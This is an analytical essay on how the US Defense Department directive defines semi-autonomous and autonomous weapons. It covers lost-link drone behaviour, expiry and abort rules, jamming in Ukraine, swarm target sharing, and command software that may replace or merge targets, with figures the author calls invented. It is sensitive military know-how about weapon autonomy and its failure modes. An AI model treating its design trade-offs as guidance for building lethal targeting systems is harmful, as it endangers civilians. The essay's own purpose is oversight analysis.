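Britain developed the Brimstone missile in the early 2000s, and the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, says it can find vehicles on the battlefield. Markoff writes that the missile can also tell tanks from cars and buses without human help, hunt for targets in a region chosen beforehand, and share its targets with other Brimstones. Markoff doesn't attribute these claims to the manufacturer or the British government, so they are weaker evidence than the official descriptions of LRASM.

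If they are accurate, the crew chooses the area and the missile determines whether anything in it is a suitable vehicle. The American directive doesn't apply to British forces, but under its definitions this would be the disputed case where the target is defined as a type of object inside an area.

Britain's best-known use of the missile looks much more like human selection. On 16 September 2011, British aircraft fired two dozen Brimstones at a group of Libyan tanks that were shelling civilians. A military spokesman said the strike destroyed eight or more tanks at once and saved many civilian lives. The crews had a particular group to attack, so the missiles didn't need to tell one tank from another. People would have struggled to guide so many missiles at the same time.

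By the spokesman's count, up to 16 of the 24 missiles did not destroy a separate tank. Several missiles may have hit the same tank, and others may have missed. To judge whether the missiles engaged only the targets the crews had selected, investigators would have to know where all 24 landed.

They would also have to know what the crews had seen. If the same missiles can search a region for tanks, they could have done so in Libya before anybody had found a tank there. They would have worked in the same way and might have destroyed the same eight tanks, but nobody would have selected the tanks.

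## What the weapon may do when contact with the operator is lost

Operators don't expect to steer a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but an armed drone's operator normally watches through its camera. If the lorry she marked turns out to be an ambulance, she can turn the drone away. A lost link, meaning degraded or broken communication between a weapon and its operator, prevents this. An enemy may have jammed the radio signal, or the drone may have flown behind a hill.

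The requirement is hardest to meet when the weapon loses contact with its operator, because she can no longer confirm that it is following the target she selected, correct it if it isn't, or cancel the attack if something changes. From then on, the weapon can act only on her last selection and the rules its designers gave it.

The link can also fail in one direction. If the operator still receives video but her commands don't reach the drone, she may have to watch it hit something she would have spared. The drone can detect only that signals have stopped arriving. If designers treat half a second without a signal as a lost link, an attack will be interrupted whenever a tree briefly blocks the signal. If they wait for a full minute, the drone may strike before any rule for lost contact applies.

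### What the two texts allow

A drone that loses contact with its operator could continue the attack, wait, return to base, abandon the attack, or search for another target. The table compares how the Department of Defense treated each behaviour in its 2012 clause on lost communications, since deleted, with how it treats each in its 2023 text.

| What the drone does | 2012 clause | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
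| Continues against the selected target | Allowed | Allowed within the limits that the commander and operator intended |
| Circles and waits for the link to return | Allowed | Allowed within the same limits |
| Flies home | Allowed | Allowed |
| Breaks off, then lands or crashes | Allowed | Allowed, and sometimes required |
| Moves on to a second target that the operator selected earlier | Allowed | Allowed within the same limits |
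| Searches for a new target and attacks it | Forbidden without senior approval | Makes the drone autonomous, if its designers intended it |

The 2012 clause only barred a weapon that had lost contact from selecting a new target and then attacking it. A drone could still look for new targets while out of contact and store their positions for the operator to consider once the link returned.

The nearest equivalent in the 2023 text requires the weapon to end an engagement, or obtain more operator input, when it can't complete the engagement within the intended limits. A drone that has lost radio contact can't obtain that input, so it must end the attack if, for example, the marked lorry disappears into a tunnel and the drone's allotted ten minutes run out.

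A lost link doesn't trigger this duty, so a drone that can still reach the lorry in time may carry on. The duty also covers only the engagement in progress, so it wouldn't stop a drone from ending its attack on the lorry and then starting a new one against a tank it had found for itself. Only the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon excludes this. With that definition, the 2023 text has much the same effect as the old clause.

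A commander can set a stricter rule, though the directive doesn't require it. The Department of Defense includes "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" among the limits, so she could order that the drone attack only while an operator is watching. If the link were then lost, the attack would fall outside the limits and the drone would have to break it off.

The glossary sets a stricter requirement for weapons that choose their own targets under supervision. Operators of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon must be able to stop an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, this means operators must be able to stop the weapon even while its communications link is failing. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the weapon cease fire when it stops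 receiving the operator's signal. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes no similar requirement, presumably because its operator has already chosen the target.

### When carrying on is allowed but wrong

The operator's decision may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. The crew of the marked lorry might stop, climb out and raise their hands. The law of war forbids attacking people who have surrendered, and an operator with a working link could see them and steer the drone away. If the drone only compares the lorry with a stored image, the lorry would match as well as before, or better, because it has stopped moving.

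People have surrendered to drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* opens with a Russian soldier's remark that he saw only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, President Zelensky announced in 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only ground robots and drones, and that the Russians defending it had surrendered. The people controlling those machines had to be able to see a surrender and hold their fire.

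The target might also change hands, or civilians might gather around it. A lorry that was carrying ammunition when the operator marked it could be in a queue outside a clinic ten minutes later. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that the software compares camera images with examples and adjusts the drone's course, but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

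No decent commander intends to hit people who are surrendering, but that intention isn't enough for the 2023 text to cover these cases, because a drone can only apply limits that somebody has turned into a test its software can perform. A ten-minute time limit is easy to write, but a rule to stop if the crew surrenders would require the software to tell raised hands from a man reaching for a branch, at speed and perhaps in the dark.

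A harder objection is that artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and few people think they should stop firing for that reason. This seems right for short flights, since a drone that loses its link three seconds before impact is in much the same position as a shell. A drone that can fly for an hour after anyone last saw the target is less like a shell, but the requirement treats both drones alike because each is attacking a target that an operator selected.

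### Expiry times and abort rules

Designers can deal with part of this problem by deciding in advance when the drone must abandon an attack. An expiry time is the easiest rule to build because it needs only an onboard clock, which a radio jammer can't stop. It works best if the clock runs from the moment a person last saw the target. If it ran from the original selection, an operator could watch a lorry for an hour and have the attack expire just before impact, even though her information was still current.

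Suppose the link fails during 100 attacks, with the time left to impact spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. Suppose also that the chance each minute of a change that would have made the operator cancel is 1% on a quiet road and about 10% in a town. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Expiry after last contact | Attacks completed | Attacks she would have cancelled, quiet road | Attacks she would have cancelled, town |
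|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 1.2 | 11 |
| None | 100 | 4.8 | 37 |

On the quiet road, a two-minute limit prevents between four and five bad attacks but gives up about 75 good ones, or 16 for each bad one it prevents. A commander might reasonably reject that limit. In the town, the same limit prevents 35 bad attacks and gives up 45 good ones, which is a much better trade-off. A single expiry time for every mission would be too strict on the road or too loose in the town.

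An abort rule makes the drone break off when a set condition is met, regardless of how much time has passed. It might break off if it loses sight of the target for more than three seconds, or if the target crosses a boundary. These conditions are fairly easy to test. A rule to break off when civilians appear would be more valuable, but the drone would have to recognise them with the same camera and software that it uses to follow the lorry. Both may already be failing because of the weather.

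The enemy can also exploit every abort rule. If drones always break off when their links fail, a cheap jammer protects any lorry that carries one. This is the best military argument for letting a drone continue against a selected target, and it explains why people under attack from those lorries would dislike a blanket duty to abort.

A drone that loses contact with its operator can circle, but this uses up its battery. Flying home requires navigation, and UNN notes that jammers in Ukraine block satellite signals as well as control channels. A drone that does get home brings a live warhead back to its crew and may show the enemy where they are. If it dives at once, it explodes on whatever is below. Planners can choose an empty field for it beforehand, but the drone must be able to navigate there.

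Designers can also make a cancel order more likely to get through by providing a slow, robust channel for it. The order needs only a few bytes, while live video needs a large, continuous flow of data, so such a channel may still carry the order after the video is lost. The operator would then be cancelling without seeing the target, perhaps because another drone or a nearby soldier had reported that the target had surrendered.

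### What jamming has done in Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most depend on a continuous link to an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this link their one critical weakness. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

One answer is to replace the radio with a cable. Drones that trail a fibre-optic line give off no signal to jam, and Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This solution fits the requirement best, because the operator can see the target and call off the attack until the end. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and the cable can break. If the pilot steers the drone by hand all the way, the American directive might not apply to it, since the directive excludes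 manually guided munitions and gives wire-guided ones as an example.

The other option is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot flies it towards the target, marks the target on her screen, and hands over the last stretch to the drone's computer. According to VPK.name's *Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ*, a Russian summary of a report by the British outlet Forces News, the computer stores the target's outline, colour and texture as a digital "fingerprint" when the pilot presses a button. If jamming then cuts the link, the computer compares each new camera frame with the fingerprint and adjusts the motors to keep the target centred. The source is weak, but the account fits the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which lists target locking and terminal guidance among the specific, predictable tasks that suit machine learning on a small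 drone.

Autonomous navigation appears to raise drones' success rate by a large amount. A March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS puts the rate at around 10 to 20% without it and around 70 to 80% with it. The report adds that one or two drones are often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent. If each drone without autonomous navigation has a 15% chance of success and the results are independent, eight drones have a 73% chance of at least one success and nine have a 77% chance, about the same as a single drone with autonomous navigation.

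The report draws on dozens of interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, so the rates are best treated as rough. They also don't measure compliance with the requirement. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, and the rates don't show how often a drone hit the vehicle its pilot had marked rather than the one beside it.

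Still, the operator's absence is usually brief. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the drones fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves. At 100 kilometres per hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds, which leaves little time for a crew to surrender or a similar vehicle to drive past. An expiry rule therefore seems to add little.

These aids were a small part of the war when CSIS wrote about them. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but it built nearly two million drones in total that year. The Decoder reports that one company's navigation module, already in mass production, costs $50 to $100, and that the most widely used guidance system can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

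### The Switchblade 600 and Operation Spiderweb

The American Switchblade 600, which the directive does cover, works the same way. Just Security reports that even its earlier versions had terminal guidance that could pursue a selected target after the data connection failed. If the operator has selected a vehicle and the munition follows that vehicle, the 2012 clause would have allowed the attack and the 2023 definition still fits, because the munition does not select a target itself.

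In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own camera and software, and detonate on impact.

An attack would count as semi-autonomous under American definitions if an operator selected the aircraft on one part of an airfield and the drone chose which of them to hit first, because software may prioritise targets that a person has selected. It would not count if the drone, after losing contact, could attack any aircraft it recognised, including ones outside the selected group. Just Security describes what the drones could do, but not how often they had to do it. Losing contact is also less risky at an airfield than in most places, because parked aircraft stay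 where they are and few civilians are among them.

### Weapons that may choose for themselves

Russia's V2U is the best-known drone that may not need an operator to select its targets. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly operate where radio control is impossible, and find, select and attack targets without an operator. Under the directive it would be an autonomous weapon, whether or not its link was working.

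It is unclear how autonomous Russia's drones in Ukraine are. In *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June 2026 presidential memorandum, CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The paper later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps the first statement uses a stricter definition, since it concerns drones that can plan a whole mission themselves. A drone can pick its own target without that ability, as the Harpy did in the 1990s using a library of radar signals.

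Ukraine may have moved in the same direction. CSIS found in March 2025 that humans still made the decision to engage. But in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of the newer Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". If that is accurate, the operator chooses an area and a class of target, which would not count as a selection under the American definition. An expert told UNN that an error somewhere in a 200-kilometre unsupervised flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or to its own side.

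The Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, is a more disputed case. A 2021 United Nations report to the Security Council described the potential use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Libyan government's use of Kargu-2s. According to Just Security, the drones identified supply convoys and retreating enemy forces and engaged them without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and states that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full.

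The missing data connection doesn't show that the Kargu-2s chose their own targets, because a Switchblade that follows a marked vehicle after its link fails is also attacking without a connection. To find out, investigators would need to establish whether an operator had marked each convoy before contact ended, which mode the drones were in, and what they struck. None of this is publicly known. STM's statement about how its drone is meant to work doesn't settle these questions either, because the forces in Libya may have used it differently. If the drones did pursue retreating soldiers without an operator, nobody could have noticed any who tried to surrender.

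### The argument from the Pacific

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It adds that the war in Ukraine has already shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can badly disrupt remotely piloted ones.

Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with no working link to its operator, so nobody can overrule it after launch. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to look for a target, and attacks. He considers this little different from firing an existing radar-guided missile, except that the seeker is smarter, and he thinks both the authorisation and the launch involve human judgment.

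One reply, suggested by the deleted 2012 clause, is that an operator who loses the link can't select new targets, but her earlier selections still stand. A missile can store a list of selected targets, such as a ship and an airfield, with a backup in case it can't find its first target, and it can follow that list without a radio link. Most of the evidence from Ukraine supports this limited kind of autonomy. The success rate rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with drones that could finish an attack without a steady link, and CSIS found that these drones typically didn't find, select and engage targets on their own.

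The reply works well for bunkers, runways and ships that somebody is tracking at the time of launch, but less well for targets that appear later. Horowitz also describes a future uncrewed fighter with orders to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. Nobody can select those bombers before the fighter takes off if they haven't yet left their bases. If communications then fail, a fighter limited to earlier selections would have to let them pass, which could lead to deaths on the ground.

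This is a real case for autonomous selection, but a narrower one than it first appears. Software can probably distinguish a heavy bomber over open ocean from anything civilian far more reliably than it can distinguish one lorry from another in a town. Horowitz similarly argues that it is easier to see how autonomous weapons could work on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that a tank would be among the hardest to get right. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. But that argument is about speed, so it would apply even if the weapon never lost contact with its operator.

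None of this requires a looser definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the Air Force wants a fighter that selects bombers on its own, it can submit the design as an autonomous weapon and show the senior reviewers how reliably the fighter recognises bombers. Horowitz, who wants the military to adopt more autonomy, doesn't think this review is an undue burden.

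## When several automated steps separate selection from engagement

A Switchblade operator marks a vehicle on her screen, and her own munition attacks it. In a networked force, however, the person who selects a target may never see the weapon that strikes it, and the weapon may belong to a different service. CSIS, for example, wants American command software that would let an army reconnaissance drone cue a navy loitering munition that is closer to the target.

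Suppose an officer at a headquarters sees a rocket launcher parked beside a farm in a satellite picture and approves an attack on it. She can make out the launch tubes, so she is about 80% sure what it is. A farmhouse stands 60 metres away, so she has in mind a small warhead and an attack before noon, when people come back from the fields. Software stores her choice, merges it with other reports, assigns a weapon, plans a route and sends the task to a drone in another unit.

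### What can get lost on the way

| Handover | What goes forward | What may get lost | What the next step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's screen to command system | Type, position, time and her approval | Her doubts, and her reasons for calling it a launcher | The vehicle is certainly a launcher |
| Command system to merged track | One label and one position, updated with new reports | Which report contributed what | All the reports concern the same vehicle |
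| Merged track to weapon assignment | A target number, a priority and a position | The farmhouse, and so the need for a small warhead | Any weapon that can destroy a launcher will do |
| Weapon assignment to route plan | An aim point and an arrival time | How uncertain the position is | The launcher will still be there |
| Route plan to drone | A route, a search area and a description of the target | The noon deadline | Whatever matches best in that area is the target |

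If the stored record contains only the word "launcher", the steps after the first handover will treat the target as certain, though the officer was only 80% sure. The record may also omit the farmhouse, because a program that matches weapons to targets needs little more than a type and a position, and its designers may not have included fields for anything else. The program could then pick a large bomb, which would hit exactly what the officer selected but also kill people she meant to spare.

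People also lose information when they pass on orders, but someone who receives an odd order can ask about it. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Replacing some of them with software frees scarce soldiers, but it also removes people who might have noticed that the target was now a tractor instead of the launcher.

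A long chain of steps makes it harder to tell who the operator is. The drone's crew operate a weapon system, so they fit the Department of Defense definition of an operator, but they didn't choose the launcher. The officer chose it, but she was using command software, which may not be a weapon system. On a strict reading, no operator selected the launcher, so the drone was not acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The department presumably reads the term more broadly, since headquarters staff often choose targets for missiles that other people launch.

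### Five handovers at 99%

Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the target's identity, so that the data still refer to the officer's launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five handovers preserve it is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. About 49 of every 1,000 engagements would then hit something that nobody had selected, even though each step looks reliable on its own.

| Chain | Engagements that go wrong, per 1,000 |
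|---|---|
| Five handovers at 99% | 49 |
| Ten handovers at 99% | 96 |
| Five handovers at 99.8% | 10 |
| Four handovers at 99.9% and one at 95% | 54 |

Five equally reliable handovers would each have to work 99.8% of the time to keep total errors to 1%. In the last row, nearly all the errors come from one bad handover, and perfecting the other four would only reduce the total from 54% to 50%.

The figure of 49 is too simple because it assumes that every drone with the wrong target finds something to hit. If half of these drones find nothing that fits and break off, about 25 engagements hit something the operator did not select.

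The errors probably aren't independent, because a scene such as a crowded lorry park is hard for every program in the chain. With five handovers at 99% accuracy, between 10 and 50 of every 1,000 targets go wrong. The figure is 10 if all five programs fail on the same targets, and 50 if no more than one program fails on any target.

A later check can catch some of the mistakes, but how many depends on what it compares. If the drone compares the vehicle in front of it with the officer's original selection and catches 80% of mismatches, the 49 errors fall to about 10. If the drone has only the route planner's description, it can't detect mistakes from the first four handovers, because the description already contains them. It can catch only errors from the last handover, which account for about 10 of the 49. Catching 80% of those removes 8 errors and leaves 41.

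Even the better check would cancel about 48 correct attacks to prevent 39 mistaken ones if it also rejected 5% of correct targets. It would also be less effective if errors overlapped. If the mistakes were concentrated in lorry parks, where the drone's camera also performs poorly and catches only 20% of them, 39 mistaken attacks would still go ahead.

All these rates are invented, and a real chain could be much better or worse. The calculation also counts three different failures as the same.

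### Two vehicles in one track

A track is the software's running record of one object, which it builds by joining successive reports. When a new report arrives, the software has to determine whether it concerns an object it is already tracking or a new one. If it mistakenly joins reports about two different vehicles, the map shows both vehicles as one target.

Suppose two sensors each locate vehicles with errors of 45 metres (one standard deviation in each direction), about the same as in the Cursor on Target sample. Two reports of the same lorry will often differ by 100 metres. To join 95% of the reports that belong together, the software has to accept differences of up to 156 metres. If two lorries are parked 100 metres apart and each sensor has detected a different one, the software will then wrongly join their reports about 73% of the time.

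A stricter limit of 50 metres would reduce these false merges to about 9%, but it would also fail to join nearly three-quarters of the reports that do belong together, leaving many duplicates on the map. Duplicates can also be dangerous. After a drone destroys the launcher, its second entry stays on the map as a target and may lead to another attack on whoever has come to help. Real tracking software can also compare speed, heading and type, so it should do considerably better than this, though two lorries in the same convoy match on all of those.

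A false merge also makes the identification look stronger than it is. If a vehicle has a 50% chance of being a launcher, and either of two independent reports alone would raise that to 60%, the two together raise it to 69%, provided they describe the same vehicle. If they describe different vehicles, the software still combines them and shows the officer 69%, when the evidence for each vehicle supports only 60%.

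Suppose the officer selects the launcher, and the software later adds a passing tractor to the launcher's track. The tractor drives off, the track follows it, and the drone strikes the tractor instead of the target she selected. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, because the strike is an unintended engagement.

It is harder to say what she selected if the merge happened earlier. Her screen then shows a launcher moving along a track, when there is really a parked launcher and a moving tractor, so no object fits her choice. The record's position matches the tractor, so a weapon that applied the engagement condition would probably accept the tractor if it looked enough like a launcher. But she decided to destroy a launcher, and the best interpretation is that she never selected the tractor. She approved an attack on something in another place, so the parked launcher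 isn't clearly her choice either, and somebody should ask her again.

### A lost target and its replacement

Software may also replace the selected target with another. This can happen by accident if the tracker loses the launcher behind some trees and gives its target number to a similar vehicle, which every later program will then treat as the launcher. The drone hits something nobody selected, but the directive treats this as a failure because the cause is again an error.

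Designers can also let the software replace one target with another. For example, if a drone reports that it can't find the launcher it was sent to strike, the assignment software may give it another target so as not to waste the flight. The second strike satisfies the requirement if the officer approved both targets, but not if the second is only a proposal awaiting her approval. Approved and proposed targets may be stored in the same database and differ only in one field, which the assignment software has to check.

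Substituting another launcher for the one the officer selected would turn her choice of one object into an order to attack a type, which the directive's definition excludes. A designer might argue that another launcher serves her purpose because she wanted to destroy launchers, but the substitution would also discard whatever she knew about the place. She would have considered only the farm, and the replacement might be in a village.

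When the replacement is deliberate, it is hard to say which product breaks the rule. The drone's makers intended it to attack only targets that an operator sends. The command software has no warhead, so its makers may say it isn't a weapon. If officials assess each product separately, both could pass, even though together they choose and destroy a vehicle that no human selected. It makes more sense to treat the combination as autonomous, at least when it works this way. The directive forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval, but someone has to assess the products together to notice that this is happening.

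A planner can avoid the problem by giving the weapon a harmless place to go. The US Air Force's experimental Golden Horde bombs communicate with each other in flight and carry rules for this. *Golden Horde* (2020), an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet, explains that the rules list acceptable options and specify what should happen if the bombs find none of them. The laboratory reports that in the first test the two bombs went to a "failsafe" location, though because of a software fault rather than a missing target.

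### A group divided among a swarm

In tests, the same bombs divided a group of targets among themselves. Janes (2021) describes the first test, on 15 December 2020, when an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs. Before the flight, planners load a "playbook" of group behaviours that the bombs turn on or off under set conditions. The bombs' seekers detected a GPS jammer, but the planner's rules gave it a lower priority, so the bombs agreed on the two highest-ranked targets. In the second test, according to AFRL, four bombs identified a "pop-up target", assigned themselves to several targets and struck them in a coordinated attack.

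A practical reason to let weapons share their target choices is that they can avoid wasting a bomb on a vehicle that another will destroy. If four bombs each pick one of ten vehicles at random without communicating, there is only a 50% chance that they pick four different ones.

Sharing data also spreads mistakes. Janes notes that the bombs pool their data to improve the whole group's information. If one bomb takes a fire engine for a launcher and the others accept its report, the group may rank the fire engine as a target, although none of the others would have made that mistake alone.

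If an operator selects a formation of ten vehicles and sends four bombs, the software can choose any of 210 sets of four vehicles, and so determines which crews the bombs hit. The directive allows this because the operator selected all ten vehicles.

This matters when the ten vehicles aren't alike. One may be parked beside a clinic, and an operator who had to name four would have left it out. By selecting all ten, she has accepted an attack on any of them, whether or not she thought about the clinic. She can prevent an attack on that vehicle by excluding it from the group or ranking it last, but only if she looks at each vehicle, which is part of the work that selecting a group saves her.

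The order and timing of the strikes also matter. If the bombs hit the first and last vehicles on a narrow road, the crews between them can't drive away. If the bombs arrive one after another, the remaining crews may surrender after the first explosion. A person choosing the second target would then have a reason to look again, but a swarm that fixed the order in advance may strike without checking.

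AFRL's fact sheet calls the Golden Horde weapons semi-autonomous because they will engage only targets or specific groups that a human operator has selected during mission planning, which is the directive's own test. Whether the second flight met this test depends on how the planner had described the pop-up target, a term that usually means a target that appears after planning is finished. An operator had selected the target if the planner had already chosen a particular radar and didn't know when it would switch on, but not if the plan only listed radars as a type to attack.

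Aerospace Testing International gives another reason for calling the weapons semi-autonomous: they follow predefined rules of engagement and an approved list of plays. But a Harpy also follows rules that people wrote beforehand, and it is autonomous. Fixed rules make a swarm's behaviour more predictable, but they don't show that a person chose its targets. Using a swarm doesn't resolve the earlier doubts about a target formation that scatters before the weapons arrive.

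### Whether command software is itself a weapon

In CSIS's paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should cover the software that directs the weapons. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator".

Bondar and Mande start from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. They argue that if software combines the sensor reports, picks a target and orders a drone to strike it, the software has selected and engaged the target, and the drone has only carried out the order. A definition that covers only the drone therefore exempts the software that makes the decision. They add that the June 2026 presidential memorandum treats AI as a stack of connected layers,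 places accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not only the munitions they direct.

They want the United States to build this software quickly, because they think it will matter more than the drones, and they warn that indefinite caution carries its own risks. Their main example is Delta, Ukraine's battle management system, which began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map and now helps coordinate around 400 types of drone. It shares live video, identifies friendly forces and keeps drones out of each other's way.

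By this account, though, people still decide whether to attack, so Delta wouldn't be an autonomous weapon even under the new definition. Maven wouldn't be one either, as long as someone approves each target. Bondar and Mande describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that can't yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. Their proposal is mostly about software they expect soon.

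One objection is that the definition could cover far too much. Bondar and Mande write that it would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, this includes a program that forecasts the weather for a bombing raid or schedules fuel deliveries to a drone unit, so these programs would need senior review. If a program changed every two weeks and one update in four counted as a substantial change, it would need six or seven new reviews a year. Officials might respond by approving everything, which would weaken the reviews of actual weapons.

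This is a strong objection to that sentence but a weaker one to the definition itself, which requires software both to select and to engage. A route planner does neither. The definition is harder to apply to programs that could do both if someone turned off the approval step. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly attack by themselves but wait for an operator's consent. Command software might similarly have a setting that sends strike orders automatically. The words "capable of" would cover that software even if nobody ever used the setting. That seems reasonable if a commander can change the setting in seconds, but excessive if the setting would take a year's work to build.

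The directive may already cover some of this software. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary. NIST's *Weapons System*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, quotes that definition, which covers weapons, "all related equipment", and whatever else the weapons need to be self-sufficient, including people and services. Software that a drone needs in order to attack could well be related equipment. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons also mentions "networked defense", including weapons that aren't at the site they protect, so its drafters had some networks in mind. But a general command system serves many weapons, each of which may work without it, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

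Another objection is that people are already responsible. The directive places its duties on the people who use these weapons, and a commander can't escape those duties by blaming a program. According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said at the time that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

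If that remains true, the new definition would change little. But making a commander responsible doesn't enable her to find a fault in software she has never seen. She can choose the target carefully and still not know that the tracker joins any two reports within 156 metres of each other. Testing and review are meant to find such faults before anyone relies on the software. Just Security, which favours a more modest update, also thinks it unclear how the present categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. It warns that definitions built around individual weapons may become harder to apply as weapons become parts of a network.

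A narrower version of the proposal would probably be enough. The directive could treat command software and the weapons it directs as one weapon system whenever the software can order a strike on a target that no operator has selected. This would exclude weather forecasts and route planners but cover a drone and a program that replaces its targets, which could otherwise be treated as two harmless products. It wouldn't help with a merged track, because in that case a person selected a target and the software lost it.

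### Keeping the choice intact

The most direct remedy is to send the officer's original selection to the weapon. Each program would add data, such as a newer position, without altering her record. The drone could then compare its sensor data with the target she approved. In the earlier calculation, this check reduced wrong strikes from 41 to 10. The record should also include her limits, so that the drone still receives the noon deadline even if the route planner does not use it.

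Sending the original record requires more data than sending a short message. A 100-kilobyte image takes more than five minutes to send over a slow military radio link of 2.4 kilobits per second, while a kilobyte of text takes about three seconds. Planners can load the image before launch unless they choose the target during the drone's flight. The original record also doesn't help when the officer selected a merged track, because the record contains the same mistake.

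Software could ask for fresh approval when something important changes. Some changes are easy to detect, such as a new target number, two tracks merging, or a lorry that seems to have moved faster than a lorry can drive. A change of weapon should also prompt a request, since the officer approved an attack with a small warhead. The directive's rule on when a weapon must break off or obtain more operator input doesn't mention a target whose track has merged with another.

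Requests for approval take time. If each of five handovers raises a question about 4% of targets, and the questions are independent, about 185 of every 1,000 targets will need a second decision. At two minutes each, that is just over six hours of work. Someone who answers 185 questions, nearly all of them false alarms, may start to approve them without checking. The request also has to reach a person who knows why the target was chosen, and the drone's crew may know nothing about the farm.

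Only tests of the whole chain can show whether these measures work together. On Golden Horde's first flight, for example, the two bombs communicated, detected the jammer and agreed on their targets. But both missed those targets because an incorrect software load kept their guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Steven Stockbridge, who led the project, told Aerospace Testing International that the team saw "good performance from the networked collaborative sub-systems". The team fixed the fault before the second flight.

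An end-to-end test would record which vehicle the officer approved and which one the drone struck. Testers would park similar vehicles close together, move the target, cut the links and install mismatched software versions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of engagements go wrong, they would need 299 successes in a row. For 0.2%, they would need about 1,500. Most of these tests would have to be simulations. Each pairing of a command tool with a type of drone is also a different chain, so ten tools and 20 types of drone make 200 pairs to test.

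The directive requires tests to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which should include faults that appear only when systems interact. It also makes the "owning Component" responsible for monitoring whether later changes call for more testing. This arrangement works for a missile that belongs to the navy. But if an army drone finds the target, another service's software assigns it and a navy munition strikes it, each service may own one part of the system without any of them owning the whole. The US Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own command software, according to CSIS, and drone manufacturers add more.

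The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might become the owner. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to integrate the services and industry in building unmanned capabilities, but the statement contains no mention of command software or testing. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

Some projects may not be monitored at all once they are in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after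 deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a fault like a false merge may appear only after months of use, when a new sensor or a software update changes which reports the system joins.

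## Who decides that a weapon is semi-autonomous, and who checks

Suppose an army office wants to buy a drone that finds enemy vehicles by itself. If the drone attacks only after an operator approves each target, the office can call it semi-autonomous and follow the ordinary rules for buying weapons. If it may attack without the operator's approval, the office usually needs six approvals from four of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

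Under the Department of Defense directive, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must each approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, these officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the way the weapon selects and engages targets takes account of the risk to everything other than those targets. Before fielding, they verify that crews have shown they can exercise that judgment, that somebody will monitor the weapon for new sources of failure, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

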